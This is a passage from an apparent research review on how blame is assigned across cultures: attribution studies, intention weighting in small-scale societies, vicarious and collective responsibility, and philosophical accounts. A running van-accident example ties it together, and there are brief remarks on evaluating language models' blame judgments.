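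A Taiwanese team repeated Morris and Peng's study of the shootings but did not get the same result. 連, 朱 and colleagues (2006), in *華人沒有基本與終極歸因偏誤嗎？* ("Do Chinese people lack the fundamental and ultimate attribution errors?"), gave versions of the two stories to 88 students at National Taiwan University. The 44 who read about a Chinese student or an American postal worker, as in the original, rated the importance of character at 4.12 on average on a seven-point scale and that of circumstances at 3.90. They leaned towards character, as Americans had in the original study. The team suspects that Morris and Peng's Chinese participants favoured circumstances because they were foreign students in the United States, and that newcomers with few resources notice the pressures of their surroundings whatever their culture. The result counts against the claim that Chinese people favour situational explanations,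 but the study had no American participants, so it leaves open whether Chinese people favour them more than Americans do.

The team's more interesting objection is that noticing a person's situation can make his character look worse. Some circumstances push people towards an act, as money troubles might push someone towards theft, while others, such as a strong rule against it, hold people back. Killing a teacher is a grave offence against Confucian ethics, so someone alert to social pressure may conclude that only an unusual person would do it. Suppose that in the van case a large sign at the depot told drivers to get out and look before reversing, and all the other drivers did so. A reader who noticed these facts about the driver's situation would probably think the driver more careless.

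Loyalty also affects how people explain an outcome. After Taiwan's presidential election in 2000, 連 and colleagues asked 24 supporters and 20 non-supporters of a losing candidate, James Soong, why he had lost. On a scale from 0 to 100, non-supporters rated the importance of his personal qualities at 69, while supporters rated it at 58 and gave more weight to circumstances. Similarly, American partisans make fewer allowances for wrongdoers on the other side. The same person can therefore favor different kinds of explanation for different people.

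Evidence from newspapers is also mixed. *News reporting in the West and the East*, a thesis comparing the *New York Times* with Japan's *Yomiuri Shimbun*, found a cultural difference in dispositional explanations for adult crime but none in coverage of youth crime or media scandals.

Some researchers have tried to change how people who know two cultures explain things by first reminding them of one culture or the other, a technique called priming. Park and colleagues cite studies in mainland China and Hong Kong in which participants gave more situational explanations after reminders of Chinese culture than after reminders of American culture. If that is right, people can have both habits of explanation and use whichever comes to mind. But priming experiments elsewhere in social psychology have often failed to replicate, so these results need more support than most.

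Studies also often use East Asia to represent everywhere outside the West, and university students to represent whole populations. The Taiwanese, Tongan and early Chinese samples all came from schools and universities, and the passers-by in Seoul came from one large city. Park and colleagues call for research in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. They cite work on Latin American societies that are collectivist, meaning that people value the group highly, but that also encourage people to see themselves as independent. These societies do not fit a scheme in which collectivism, interdependence and situational explanation go together. A developer could not use a comparison of Seoul and Los Angeles to predict how people in Lagos or Lima would explain a van accident.

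### More situational, but no more lenient

People in interdependent cultures blame and punish offenders as much as people in independent ones, and sometimes more, according to Park and colleagues' summary of studies of individuals, which include work by Feinberg, Fang and colleagues. If explaining an act by its circumstances excused the person, we would expect interdependent cultures to blame offenders less. *A World of Blame to Go Around* (Feinberg, Fang and colleagues, 2019) begins from the observation that many collectivist cultures are known for strict, retributive justice. National penal systems are weak evidence by themselves, because governments set sentences for many reasons, and the United States, the standard example of an individualist country, has the death penalty and a very high rate of imprisonment.

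Feinberg's team found that Americans' judgments of blame and punishment depended on how far they thought the offender had acted of his own free will, while Chinese participants cared more about how much the harm disrupted social harmony. Someone who judges by social harmony can accept that the driver was too tired to think straight and still blame the driver heavily, because exhaustion doesn't reduce the disruption the accident caused.

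Park and colleagues tested the related idea that people in some cultures rely less on causal attributions of any kind when deciding how much to blame someone. In their Study 1A, 223 people in the United States read about everyday misdeeds, such as stealing and using a cousin's credit card, and rated from 1 to 7 how much blame each person deserved. They then chose between two explanations of each act: the person was the type to do it, or some situations could lead the person to do it. They also completed a questionnaire about their self-concepts.

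Both the more independent and the more interdependent participants assigned more blame when they chose the explanation by character over the one by situation. The difference was 0.84 points of blame among the more independent participants and 0.40 among the more interdependent. These differences are twice the reported slopes of 0.42 and 0.20, which give the change in blame per unit of attribution, because Park and colleagues coded the two explanations as 1 and −1, two units apart.

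Study 1B compared 91 European American students with 76 East Asian American students at one Texan university. The students rated the cause of each act on a seven-point scale from the situation to the person. For each point toward the person, blame rose by 0.38 points among the European Americans and 0.23 among the East Asian Americans. Suppose two readers of the accident report, one following each group's pattern, both move four points along that scale, from mostly the driver to mostly the shift. The first reader's blame would fall by about 1.5 points and the second's by about 0.9, so the same explanation would excuse the driver less for the second reader.

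The East Asian American students also gave slightly more blame on average, 5.47 compared with 5.24. Park and colleagues report this as a real difference, but each average has a standard error of about 0.1, so a gap of that size could be chance. The safer conclusion is that the study found no sign that these students were more lenient.

In further studies, participants chose punishments for crimes ranging from assaults that broke a bone to killings, on a scale from no punishment to life in prison without parole. Again the link between attribution and punishment was weaker for Asian American participants (0.14 against 0.20 in one study, and 0.13 against 0.27 in another). When the same participants predicted whether the offender would commit another crime, the two groups relied on attributions almost equally (0.26 against 0.30, and 0.30 against 0.34). These results hint that both groups thought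 an offender's character helped predict what he would do next, but differed over how far it should determine what he deserved. This evidence is weak because a later study found a larger difference between the groups when participants predicted whether the offender would fit back into the community.

These studies explain only part of the puzzle. Park and colleagues drew all their samples in the United States, so they compared Americans of different backgrounds or self-concepts, and people in Seoul or Shanghai may judge differently. In Study 1A, fewer than one participant in ten was East Asian or East Asian American. Asian American participants cited circumstances more than European Americans did in only a few cases, such as crimes by people with a criminal record. This may be because the stories included so little about anyone's circumstances. Participants also assigned blame before they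 explained the act. If European Americans feel more need to make their explanations fit their verdicts, as some research suggests, that alone could produce a stronger link between their explanations and the blame they assign.

Other evidence points the other way. In a 2023 study that Park and colleagues cite, participants had to think about the personal and situational causes of an act, and interdependent participants then relied on situational explanations more than independent participants did when assigning blame. In other research, Chinese participants judged a person who committed fraud to be less immoral if the story made clear that a supervisor had asked for it or that the person was under financial pressure. So the weaker link in Park's studies may depend on how vividly a story presents the pressures on a person. The van driver's pressures are presented fairly vividly, so a Chinese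 or Korean reader might well make a large allowance for them.

The evidence indicates that people who agree about what caused an act can disagree about how much that cause reduces the blame, and that people who attribute more to circumstances don't always judge less harshly.

So a language model can explain conduct by circumstances without adopting a more lenient theory of blame, or a more "Eastern" one. A chatbot could spend most of its answer on the rota and the manager's inaction and still assign the driver 80% of the fault. Another could call the driver careless but assign 40%, because the manager knew about the danger. Counting how often each mentions circumstances would wrongly rank the first as more lenient. A better test would be to give the model the same accident twice, once after a 6-hour shift and once after a 14-hour one, and compare the shares of blame. If the model discusses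 fatigue only in the second case but gives the driver the same share in both, it is treating exhaustion as a cause but not as an excuse. A developer who made a model talk more about circumstances to suit Korean users would be imitating how people in Seoul explained the six acts, and would still have to find out how severely those users would judge a tired driver.

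## How much do intentions count in different societies?

The van driver never meant to hurt the cyclist, which is a more basic excuse than exhaustion. In every society where researchers have asked, people consider a wrongdoer's reasons at least some of the time, and they usually judge deliberate harm more harshly than accidental harm. Societies differ in the weight they give intention, meaning how much more mildly people judge the same harm when it was an accident. That weight is very large in Los Angeles and close to zero on one Fijian island, and it also depends on what the person did.

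### Ten societies and four wrongs

*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) is the widest comparison so far. The researchers told short stories to 322 people in ten places. Two were Western, Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa in rural Ukraine. The other eight were small-scale societies, including the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania; the Himba, livestock herders in Namibia; and the villagers of Yasawa, an island in Fiji.

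Each participant heard four stories, in which a man hit someone, took another person's bag, poisoned a village's water or ate a forbidden food. In some versions he did it deliberately and in others by mistake, for example because the bag looked like his own. Other versions left out his intention and gave him a reason to act or not to act. For example, he could see that the bag held expensive things or nothing of value. Participants rated how bad the act was, how much punishment he deserved and what others would think of him on five-point scales.

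Across the ten societies, the odds of a judgment one point harsher were five times as high when the man acted deliberately or had a motive. If half the listeners would call an accidental act bad or very bad, that factor would raise the share to about 83%. For theft the factor was 20, which would raise the share from half to 95%, perhaps because taking a bag by mistake is hardly theft. The factor was 7 for poisoning. For the food taboo it was only 1.5, which is small enough to be due to chance.

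Intention had the largest effect in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. Among the Himba and on Yasawa, it made no significant difference overall. The societies disagreed most about how much intention mattered for theft, somewhat for poisoning and hitting, and hardly at all for the food taboo. In the theft and poisoning stories, intention mattered a lot in the two Western places and little or not at all to the Hadza, the Himba and the Yasawans. Even so, listeners everywhere thought these two wrongs harmed the victims most.

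The food result is weak support for an older idea that people judge violations of purity without regard to intention. People in Los Angeles may not have cared what the man ate. If so, they would have blamed him little whether or not he acted intentionally. Kupfer and colleagues also describe newer studies that gave equally clear information about intention for disgusting and harmful acts. In those studies, intention mattered equally for both, even in Iran, where purity is an important part of morality.

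A separate set of stories tested excuses for hitting someone. Nearly everywhere, people largely or wholly excused a man who hit someone in self-defense, or because he had to get past them to reach a bucket to put out a fire. People in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa even praised the man who defended himself. They also excused a man a good deal if he was insane or mistakenly believed he was breaking up a real fight, but people on Yasawa did not excuse him at all for either reason. No society excused a man who hit a weak person to toughen him up, sincerely believing this was admirable.

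These results rest on few people per society, with 66 on Yasawa and an average of about 28 in each of the other nine places. Since each person heard four stories, about 33 people on Yasawa heard any one combination of wrong and level of intention, compared with an average of about 14 elsewhere. *How not to combine ethnography and experiments*, a critical commentary, argues that a fuller account of local life would have cast doubt on whether the numbers from different places are comparable. Combining stated intentions and motives in one measure is also a problem, because someone who refuses to guess a man's intention from the contents of a bag will seem indifferent to intention, even if a clear statement of it would have changed their judgment.

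### Accidents and failed attempts in Fiji

In *Weighing Outcome vs. Intent Across Societies*, McNamara, Willard and colleagues returned to Yasawa with stories that stated what the person knew and wanted. They also added failed attempts, in which someone tries to do harm but causes none. Comparing how people judge failed attempts and accidents shows whether they think a bad intention or a bad outcome is worse.

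The participants were 151 Yasawans, 561 Canadians and Americans, and 219 Indo-Fijians, whose ancestors came from India as indentured labourers. The table shows how far their ratings of two kinds of act differed from their ratings of an accident, in points on a five-point scale from extremely good to extremely bad.

| Group | Failed attempt | Deliberate harm |
|---|---|---|
| Yasawans | 0.20 better | 0.29 worse |
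| Indo-Fijians | 0.85 worse | 1.36 worse |
| North Americans | 0.50 worse | 0.66 worse |

Yasawans thought an accident slightly worse than a failed attempt, while the other two groups thought the attempt clearly worse. Yasawans still took intention into account, since they judged deliberate harm the worst.

The Indo-Fijians gave intention at least as much weight as the North Americans did. This is more surprising than the Yasawan result, because the Indo-Fijians also rely on strong family ties and live with a marked social hierarchy, so a general contrast between individualist and collectivist societies would group them with the Yasawans. The size of their figures calls for some caution, because they rated the accidents' effect on the victims as slightly positive, which suggests that some of them understood the stories differently.

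Yasawans gave an average answer almost exactly in the middle when asked whether the person in the accidents had acted on purpose or by accident, more than a point closer to "on purpose" than the other groups. They may therefore have judged the accidents severely partly because they doubted that the harm was accidental. That cannot be the whole explanation, because they thought the failed attempts were more deliberate than the accidents and still judged the attempts less bad.

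### Which part of an intention counts

People who care equally about intention may still look for different things. *Effects of Culture and Gender on Judgments of Intent and Responsibility* (Plaks, Fortune and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes distal intent, the larger aim a person has in mind while acting, from proximal intent, conscious control of the physical act. Someone who shoots an enemy normally has both, since they want to kill and they pull the trigger deliberately.

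To separate them, Plaks and colleagues wrote stories about Barbara, who plans to poison her husband John. In one version, John dies of an allergic reaction to another dish while Barbara is thinking about killing him. In another, she deliberately pours the poison that kills him while thinking about something else. The researchers had 156 students in Toronto and 203 in Changchun, in northern China, read one version each, and combined their ratings of Barbara's responsibility, intention and blame into a score from 0 to 5.

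The Canadian students judged Barbara more harshly when she had the aim in mind but no control of the death (4.38) than when she had control but not the aim (3.73). The Chinese students tended to judge her more harshly when she had control but not the aim (4.19) than when she had the aim but no control (3.61). Compared with having neither, control alone barely raised the Canadians' score, from 3.70 to 3.73, but raised the Chinese students' score from 2.50 to 4.19.

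A second study, with a different murder plot and a scale from 0 to 6, compared 69 North Americans with 224 people from India, Pakistan and Bangladesh. The North Americans again put more weight on the aim (4.61 against 3.52), while the South Asians rated the two cases about the same (4.10 and 4.25). The researchers had meant to recruit only North Americans online, but they left the restriction off by mistake and used the responses from the South Asians who took part. The groups therefore differed in age and religiosity as well as culture, which makes this supporting evidence at best.

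If the pattern is real, someone who cares less about what a person wanted may care more about whether the person acted knowingly. Such a reader might blame the van driver more for being fully in control of the decision to reverse. That is a guess, because every version of Barbara had wanted her husband dead at some point, whereas the driver never wanted any harm.

Regional labels are a poor guide here too. Plaks and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which Hindus and Protestants punished an intentional killing equally, but Hindus punished an unintentional killing more than Protestants did. Yet in McNamara's study, the Indo-Fijians, who are mostly Hindu or Muslim, thought accidents were less bad than either of the other groups did.

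### Why the weight might differ

McNamara and colleagues explain the Yasawan results by a norm that anthropologists call **opacity of mind**. In many Pacific societies, and in some Maya and Arctic communities, people hold that nobody can really know what another person is thinking, and often that speculating about it is improper. People who seldom discuss intentions may not think of them when judging an act.

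To test this, the team asked 72 Yasawans and 132 Canadian students to list either thoughts or actions that God would or would not want from them, and then to judge a story. After listing thoughts, Yasawans rated failed attempts 0.76 points worse, and almost a full point more deserving of punishment, than after listing actions. Neither their ratings of accidents nor any of the Canadians' ratings changed significantly. This suggests that Yasawans can readily judge by intention when something draws their attention to it. But participants also had to consider whether God punishes bad thoughts, which could have made a bad intention seem more punishable without making it any easier for them to think about minds. The sample was also small, which is a particular concern in priming studies.

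It is also unclear what the norm means to the people who follow it. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (Barrett and Saxe, 2021) draws on Alan Rumsey's fieldwork among the Ku Waru of highland Papua New Guinea. In legal disputes there, people insist that only God can know someone's reasons. Yet Ku Waru parents and children talk about lying and deceit much more than North American families do. Rumsey concludes that the norm warns people not to trust what others claim about their own intentions. If he is right, a Ku Waru listener might care a great deal whether the driver meant to hit the cyclist, but put little trust in the driver's claim that it was an accident.

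Another explanation, from Curtin, Barrett and colleagues in *Kinship intensity and the use of mental states in moral judgment*, is how tightly family ties organise people's lives. They scored the ten societies for kinship intensity on nine features, including cousin marriage, clans, extended households and land owned by kin groups, and reanalysed answers from 321 of the participants. In a society with an average score, people judged deliberate theft 0.94 standard deviations more harshly than taking something by mistake. The gap was 0.41 in a society one standard deviation above average in kinship intensity, and 1.47 in a society one standard deviation below. The pattern was weaker for hitting and poisoning, and too weak to detect for the food taboo.

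For hitting, the difference between societies seems to come almost entirely from how people judge accidents. People in societies with denser kinship judged a deliberate blow about as harshly as people elsewhere, but they judged an accidental one more harshly. Giving intention little weight would therefore mean harsher blame for the van driver, but not for someone who had aimed at the cyclist.

Curtin and colleagues suggest that ignoring intention can keep the peace. Suppose a man kills someone from another clan. The killer's relatives will be sure it was an accident, the victim's relatives will be sure it was murder, and nobody neutral is available to decide. If everyone expects a fixed payment for any death, the clans can settle the matter without agreeing on whether he meant to kill.

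The argument is plausible, but ten societies are too few to establish it. Yasawa and the Sursurunga of Papua New Guinea had the two highest kinship scores, yet intention shifted judgments by 0.08 standard deviations on Yasawa and by 0.85 among the Sursurunga. Something besides kinship must matter, and opacity of mind is one possibility.

Kupfer and colleagues offer a broader cost-benefit account, arguing that everyone can reason about other people's minds but does so when it is worth the trouble. Working out an intention takes effort, may give the wrong answer and can start a quarrel. It is most useful when it helps someone decide whom to trust, so it is less useful where family ties already determine whom a person will live and work with. Opacity norms and dense kinship would then be two of the conditions that affect whether people consider intentions, along with danger, scarcity and lack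 of time.

Experiments within single societies fit this account. Participants judge accidental harm more harshly when researchers keep them busy with another task, even though they can still tell that it was accidental. A case from East Africa also fits. Turkana cattle raiders discuss a suspected deserter's motives, such as cowardice, before they punish him, even though kinship matters a great deal in their society.

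The account is weak because it can explain almost any result after the fact. If the Indo-Fijians had ignored intention, their close families would have been the explanation. Because they considered it, the explanation can instead be that their standing depends on other people's opinion of their goodness, which makes it useful to think about other people's minds. A proper test would first measure the drawbacks and benefits of such thinking, then predict people's judgments. It would also have to measure how hard the thinking is because, as Barrett and Saxe note, even a small benefit would be enough if it took little effort.

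### The same people sometimes ignore intention

Western law often disregards intention too, so these differences do not simply separate modern peoples, who care about intentions, from traditional ones, who do not. Under **strict liability**, a person is liable for an act or its result without proof of a guilty state of mind. Kupfer and colleagues give examples including drink-driving in England, selling alcohol to a minor in the United States, and most breaches of contract. Many places used to excuse a dog's owner the first time it bit someone, assuming the owner could not have known it was dangerous, but now hold the owner liable from the first bite.

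Lawmakers defend these rules with arguments much like those in the cost-benefit account. Intentions can be difficult or expensive to prove, the penalties are often small, and the person who keeps the dog or sells the alcohol is in the best position to prevent harm. Ordinary Americans seem to find such rules natural. In a study that Barrett and Saxe cite, adults without legal training gave intention little weight when judging violations of a fixed limit, such as a speed limit, but did consider it for reckless driving. In another, people judged a truck driver who hit a cyclist after running over an unforeseeable nail. They held the driver more liable when the truck was carrying dangerous chemicals.

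Strict liability also turns up in records of many small-scale societies. Curtin and colleagues searched ethnographies of 146 societies and found enough evidence to classify 38. Of these, 16 clearly had strict liability, 10 were intermediate and 12 lacked it. Most of the evidence concerned killings. Among the Suku of what is now the Democratic Republic of Congo, a killer's side owed two slaves whether or not the death was an accident. In an intermediate case from Albania, two men were examining a revolver that neither knew was loaded when it went off and killed one of them. The community treated the survivor as guilty of murder but, because of the circumstances, accepted a payment instead of his life. Societies with denser kinship were somewhat more likely to have strict liability, but the estimate was so imprecise that the opposite could be true.

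Barrett and Saxe object to classifying whole societies in this way, since a rule about killings may not apply to anything else. Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe an example from Madagascar. People there believe that incest brings catastrophe on the community even if the couple did not know they were related, and innocent people must help repair the damage. When someone breaks a neighbour's bucket or kills a neighbour's chicken, however, the same adults accept an apology and repayment if it was an accident but call a village assembly if it was deliberate. Astuti and Bloch find that even in cases of incest, people understand that the couple may not have meant any wrong, but they worry more about what the act does to society.

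In Barrett's ten societies, too, the effect of intention varied about as much between wrongs as between societies. Some of the variation between societies may come from different standards of care rather than different views of intention. People who depend on scarce water might think it careless to put anything in a shared supply, however harmless it seemed. They could accept that the poisoner made an honest mistake and still think he should have known better. Readers of the van report could likewise disagree about whether reversing without looking behind is ever a reasonable mistake.

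People can demand payment without blaming the person who pays. American courts can order compensation for an injury that nobody intended, and reserve punitive damages for conduct such as reckless indifference. In Enga communities in Papua New Guinea, village courts set compensation for first offences and accidents without considering intention, and relatives usually help to pay it. Serious or repeated offences go to the formal courts, which do consider intention. So someone who insists that the van driver compensate the cyclist even for an accident may think no worse of the driver than a reader in Los Angeles does.

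## When are groups, leaders and relatives blamed for what one person did?

Enga relatives can help to pay for an accident without being blamed for it. Elsewhere, people criticise someone for what another person did, which is called **vicarious blame**. It usually falls on leaders and relatives. Blaming an organisation isn't vicarious if the organisation itself did something wrong, as the delivery firm arguably did when it set 14-hour shifts. A reader of the accident report might blame the firm, hold the manager answerable for it, or expect the driver's family to make amends, and an argument for one of these may not support the others.

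### Tracing an event to a person or a group

East Asians seem more inclined than North Americans to explain events by the character of a group. *Culture and the Construal of Agency* (Menon, Morris and colleagues, 1999) compared newspaper coverage of "rogue trader" scandals, in which one employee's trading causes huge losses. American newspapers wrote more about the trader, while Japanese newspapers wrote more about the organisation. Participants in the United States and Hong Kong then read about a badly adjusted team member who caused problems at work. Americans were more likely to attribute the problems to his character, for example by seeing him as a shirker. Hong Kong participants more often cited the character of the team, which had failed to integrate him.

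A team is also part of its members' circumstances, so the Hong Kong participants may simply have been giving situational explanations. A further study tested this with a story in which either a bull or a herd charges a farmer, knocks him down and escapes. Participants rated causes in the animals, such as aggressiveness, and causes in the situation, such as something the farmer did. Morris and colleagues report that Americans gave more weight to character when a single bull charged, while Chinese participants did so when a herd charged. A general habit of attending to circumstances would not produce that reversal.

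Under time pressure, Americans gave even more weight to the character of the single bull, and Chinese participants to that of the herd. Similarly, when people read about a pharmacy that mixed up a medicine, those who dislike ambiguity gave more weight to the worker's character if they were American and to the pharmacy's if they were from Hong Kong. People who skim the van report may likewise differ more than people who study it. The same contrast between individual and group causes appears in tests of language models, such as those in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026).

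### Leaders who had no part in the harm

In 1996, Japan's health minister apologised publicly and took a 20% pay cut because his ministry's negligence had let HIV contaminate blood products. He had joined the ministry long after the harm occurred. Zemba, Young and Morris (2006), in *Blaming leaders for organizational accidents*, use the case to illustrate proxy logic, their term for blaming an organisation and then extending the blame to whoever represents it now, even if that person did nothing to cause the harm.

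Their first study used an accident much like the one in the van case. They posted questionnaires to a random sample of residents of Kashiwa, a city near Tokyo, and 325 people took part. In the scenario, a shipping company employee who habitually speeds hits someone, causing an injury that takes a week to heal. The company strictly forbids speeding. The driver's manager retires just after the accident and a new one takes over. The table gives average ratings of responsibility, from 1 (not at all) to 4 (fully), according to what the driver was doing at the time.

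| Who is responsible? | Helping a friend move house | Helping his manager move house | Driving for work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 3.95 | 3.91 | 3.98 |
| Company | 1.78 | 1.99 | 3.52 |
| Manager at the time | 1.95 | 2.35 | 3.11 |
| New manager | 1.50 | 1.48 | 2.06 |

The new manager's rating is low even in the last column, but it rises with the company's rating, and nothing he did explains the rise. Respondents apparently blamed him, rather than only meaning that he should now put things right. Those who rated him more responsible were more likely to want him to apologise and to lose pay or pay a fine, but no more likely to want him to improve training or monitoring.

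Respondents may have assumed that he already worked for the company and had some influence. To rule this out, the next study described a new school principal who arrived after a cook had forgotten to refrigerate some eggs and a pupil had got food poisoning. On a similar four-point scale, 60 Japanese and 56 American students rated the cook almost fully responsible. The Japanese students held the school more responsible than the American students did (an average of 3.84 against 2.94), and the new principal too (2.16 against 1.29). They were also more willing to cut the principal's pay (1.84 against 1.03).

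Zemba and colleagues found that Japanese and American students who blamed the school extended more of that blame to the new principal if they thought he represented the school. How much control they thought he'd had made no detectable difference, but this is weak evidence that perceived control doesn't matter. The researchers had excluded the two participants who thought he could have prevented the poisoning, and the remaining participants' views of his control varied little.

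In a third study, two factories on a lake release harmless wastes, which combine into a poison that nobody could have predicted. The factories belong to one company, to two companies, or to two companies that merge after the release but before anyone discovers the harm. The same two chief executives are in charge throughout, and the late merger gives them no extra control. Yet 81 Japanese students rated the executives' responsibility at 8.41 out of 10 after a merger, 6.93 for separate companies and 8.22 for a single company. The ratings from 81 American students were 4.96, 5.93 and 7.22 respectively. The Japanese students treated the merged company as if it had always been one, while the Americans treated it more like two. The Americans were not strict about fault either, since they still held executives "somewhat responsible" for a harm that no one could have foreseen.

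One reason to blame a leader is that an organisation cannot be imprisoned or feel ashamed. In another experiment by Zemba, participants who blamed the organisation more also blamed its innocent manager more, but only when the organisation was hard to punish directly. If that holds generally, fining the delivery firm heavily might reduce demands for its director to resign.

Most leaders have been in their jobs for some time, and people may blame them for neglecting their duties. The psychologist V. Lee Hamilton and the legal scholar Joseph Sanders studied this kind of blame in Japan and the United States. According to Zemba and colleagues' summary of the pair's early work, people in both countries judge someone by what he did and what he should have done. What he should have done depends on his role, so people would hold the depot manager more responsible than a co-worker who noticed the same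 exhaustion. Hamilton and Sanders found that Japanese respondents gave relatively more weight to roles, while Americans gave relatively more to the person's state of mind.

*Punishment and the Individual in the United States and Japan*, by Hamilton, Sanders and colleagues, reports surveys about everyday misdeeds in Detroit, Yokohama and Kanazawa. Americans were more likely than Japanese respondents to favour retribution or isolating the offender. In both countries, support for these punishments was lowest when the offender and victim were close and highest when they were strangers. *Everyday Justice* (1994), a book based on surveys in the same cities, covers both responsibility and punishment. By this pattern, people in either country would punish the van driver more harshly for injuring an unknown cyclist than for injuring a colleague in the depot yard.

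### A grandfather's wrongs

Relatives usually have no duty to supervise each other at work, so blaming them needs a different explanation. In *Familial Guilt*, Lee and Holyoak (2022) asked 649 Americans and 641 South Koreans about Brian, a middle-aged lawyer. Decades earlier, a factory owner named Sam exploited the O'Neal family, and its two youngest members died while working for him. Brian has won the lottery and wants to give away $10,000, and he must divide it between educating the O'Neals' needy descendants and a charity for hungry children. Korean participants read a version set in Seoul.

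Each participant read one of eight versions. Sam was Brian's biological grandfather, his grandfather by adoption, his grandmother's second husband, or no relation. Brian had either been to college on Sam's money, through an inheritance or a scholarship, or received nothing from him. All three factors affected how much participants thought the O'Neals should get:

- **Closeness.** The average was $6,875 for a biological grandson, $6,412 for an adoptive one, $6,069 for a step-grandson and $5,859 for a stranger. Only the gaps between the biological grandson and the last two were statistically clear.
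- **Benefit.** The average was $6,629 if Brian had benefited from Sam's money and $5,998 if he had not.
- **Country.** Koreans gave $6,996 on average, and Americans $5,647.

Participants thought a stranger who won the lottery should give the O'Neals more than half, so most of this money has nothing to do with inherited blame. They also rated how responsible Brian should feel, from 1 to 5. The average was 2.90 in Korea and 2.03 in the United States, though only 285 of the Americans answered because the researchers added the question partway through. This rating still doesn't quite measure blame, because someone can think a grandson ought to feel responsible, and admire him for it, without thinking he deserves criticism.

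Lee and Holyoak expected closeness to matter more in Korea, where people might see a family as a single moral unit, but found no such pattern. Koreans held Brian more responsible even when he was unrelated to Sam and had gained nothing. How strongly participants identified with their own families explained almost none of the difference between the countries. Koreans may feel more strongly that someone should repair an old injustice, no matter who. The idea of inherited or shared guilt is common. Lee and Holyoak cite a search of ethnographies that found signs of collective guilt in 45 of 71 societies.

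### Sharing responsibility within a group

When several people contribute to a harm, an observer has to decide how much each of them is responsible. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, offer a formula. If a person's act was a cause of the outcome, the **degree of responsibility** is

1 / (1 + k)

where k is the fewest other changes needed before the act becomes decisive, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it. If the act was not a cause, the degree is 0.

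Suppose 11 people vote and a candidate wins 6 to 5. Any one supporter could have reversed the result by switching sides. No other change is needed, so k is 0 and each supporter's degree of responsibility is 1. If the candidate wins 11 to 0, five other supporters would have to switch, making the vote 6 to 5, before one supporter's switch could change the result. So k is 5, and each supporter's degree is 1/6.

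These numbers are not shares, since six people in the close vote each have a degree of 1. They also don't measure blame. Suppose the cyclist would have been safe if the driver had looked, if the manager had sent the driver home, or if the cyclist had taken another street. Then all three have a degree of 1.

Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate **degree of blame**. It is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to have, averaged over the possibilities, given what they knew or should have known. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and nobody knows which. The man with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Suppose the depot manager had heard about the exhausted drivers and should have seen a 4% chance that doing nothing would be decisive in an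 injury. The manager's degree of blame would be 0.04. If the manager had heard nothing and could reasonably put the chance at 1%, it would be 0.01. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out intentions and the alternatives people had, so their definition cannot distinguish a manager who was saving money from one who was afraid of being fired.

People's judgments partly follow the formula. Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, showed 40 Americans the results of votes in five-member committees and asked how important one member's vote was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Decisive votes scored about 20 points more than votes that would have been decisive if one other vote had changed, which scored about 32 points more than votes that needed four others to change. But people also rated a vote as more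 important when fewer votes caused the outcome. The only vote for a policy that needed one scored 22 points more than one of five votes for a policy that needed all five, although both were decisive. In later experiments, a vote's importance mattered more for judgments of responsibility, while how surprising it was mattered more for judgments of wrongfulness.

Acting in a group can also reduce punishment. Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations*, gave 1,002 Americans stories in which someone acts alone or with others. In one, Stacey realises that a climbing harness is faulty and straps her friend Kate into it anyway, and Kate falls to her death. In the group version, two other people do this with her. Participants gave Stacey a milder punishment if she was part of a group. For deliberate killings, the odds of a harsher rating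 were about 1.8 times as high for someone who acted alone as for someone who acted in a group. For accidental killings they were about 1.5 times as high, and for failed attempts there was no difference.

The researchers conclude that people see each member of a group as less of a cause of the death. A failed attempt causes no death, so the members have no causal role to share. The researchers looked for further support in victimless acts that people find disgusting. They predicted that the reduction for groups would be larger for harmful acts than for victimless ones, but it was not reliably larger in a direct comparison with 752 participants. A follow-up with 479 people, using only victimless acts, found no clear reduction. The failed attempts are therefore better evidence for the researchers' conclusion than the victimless acts.

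Even if each person is punished more mildly, the total punishment can be greater because there are three people to punish. The van case is also different because Stacey and her friends do the same thing together, whereas the driver failed to look and the manager failed to act, hours or weeks apart. These experiments give little reason to expect that blaming the manager would make people easier on the driver. In Kashiwa, the driver's rating stayed close to the maximum however much people blamed his company.

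### Can anyone be guilty of what someone else did?

In *Collective Responsibility* (1948), the Welsh philosopher H. D. Lewis argued that only individuals bear moral responsibility and that nobody can be morally responsible for another person's conduct. He called the opposite view barbarous at a time when many people were debating the guilt of ordinary Germans. He thought people were guilty only of conduct they themselves believed to be wrong. If guilt could spread through a group, people would be guilty of things they could not have prevented and might not have heard of.

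This is a strong argument against blaming the driver's brother. But Lewis's test for guilt would also excuse a driver who was too tired to think about whether reversing blind was wrong, and most people do blame carelessness. His argument also doesn't settle whether the firm is to blame. Someone who blames the firm for its rota is blaming it for its own conduct, unless the firm is nothing more than the people in it.

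Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, replied to the general question by dividing it. His *Collective Responsibility* (1968) distinguishes four arrangements, which the van case can illustrate:

- Liability without fault. The firm pays for the cyclist's injury even if it did nothing wrong. Feinberg held that liability can pass from one party to another in this way but guilt cannot. He thought it most reasonable to make a group liable when its members have close ties and can control one another.
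- A fault that everyone shares, though only one person's fault does harm. Every driver at the depot reverses without looking, and one of them hits somebody.
- A harm to which each member contributes through a fault of his or her own. Three directors approve the rota, each knowing that it is dangerous.
- A fault of the group that is not a fault of any member. Feinberg's example is a train full of passengers whom a single gunman robs. Together they could have overpowered him, but nobody can blame any one passenger for not going first. At the firm, perhaps each department follows sensible rules, but no department is in charge of adding up a driver's hours.

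Feinberg's last arrangement raises the question of whether an organisation can be an agent, something that acts for reasons. Peter French argued in *The Corporation as a Moral Person* (1979) that a company can be. It has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who decides what and rules for what counts as a company decision. When directors follow those rules, their separate acts become an act of the company. The company may have reasons for that act, such as an expansion plan, that none of the directors personally cares about. French concluded that companies can intend things and deserve blame for them.

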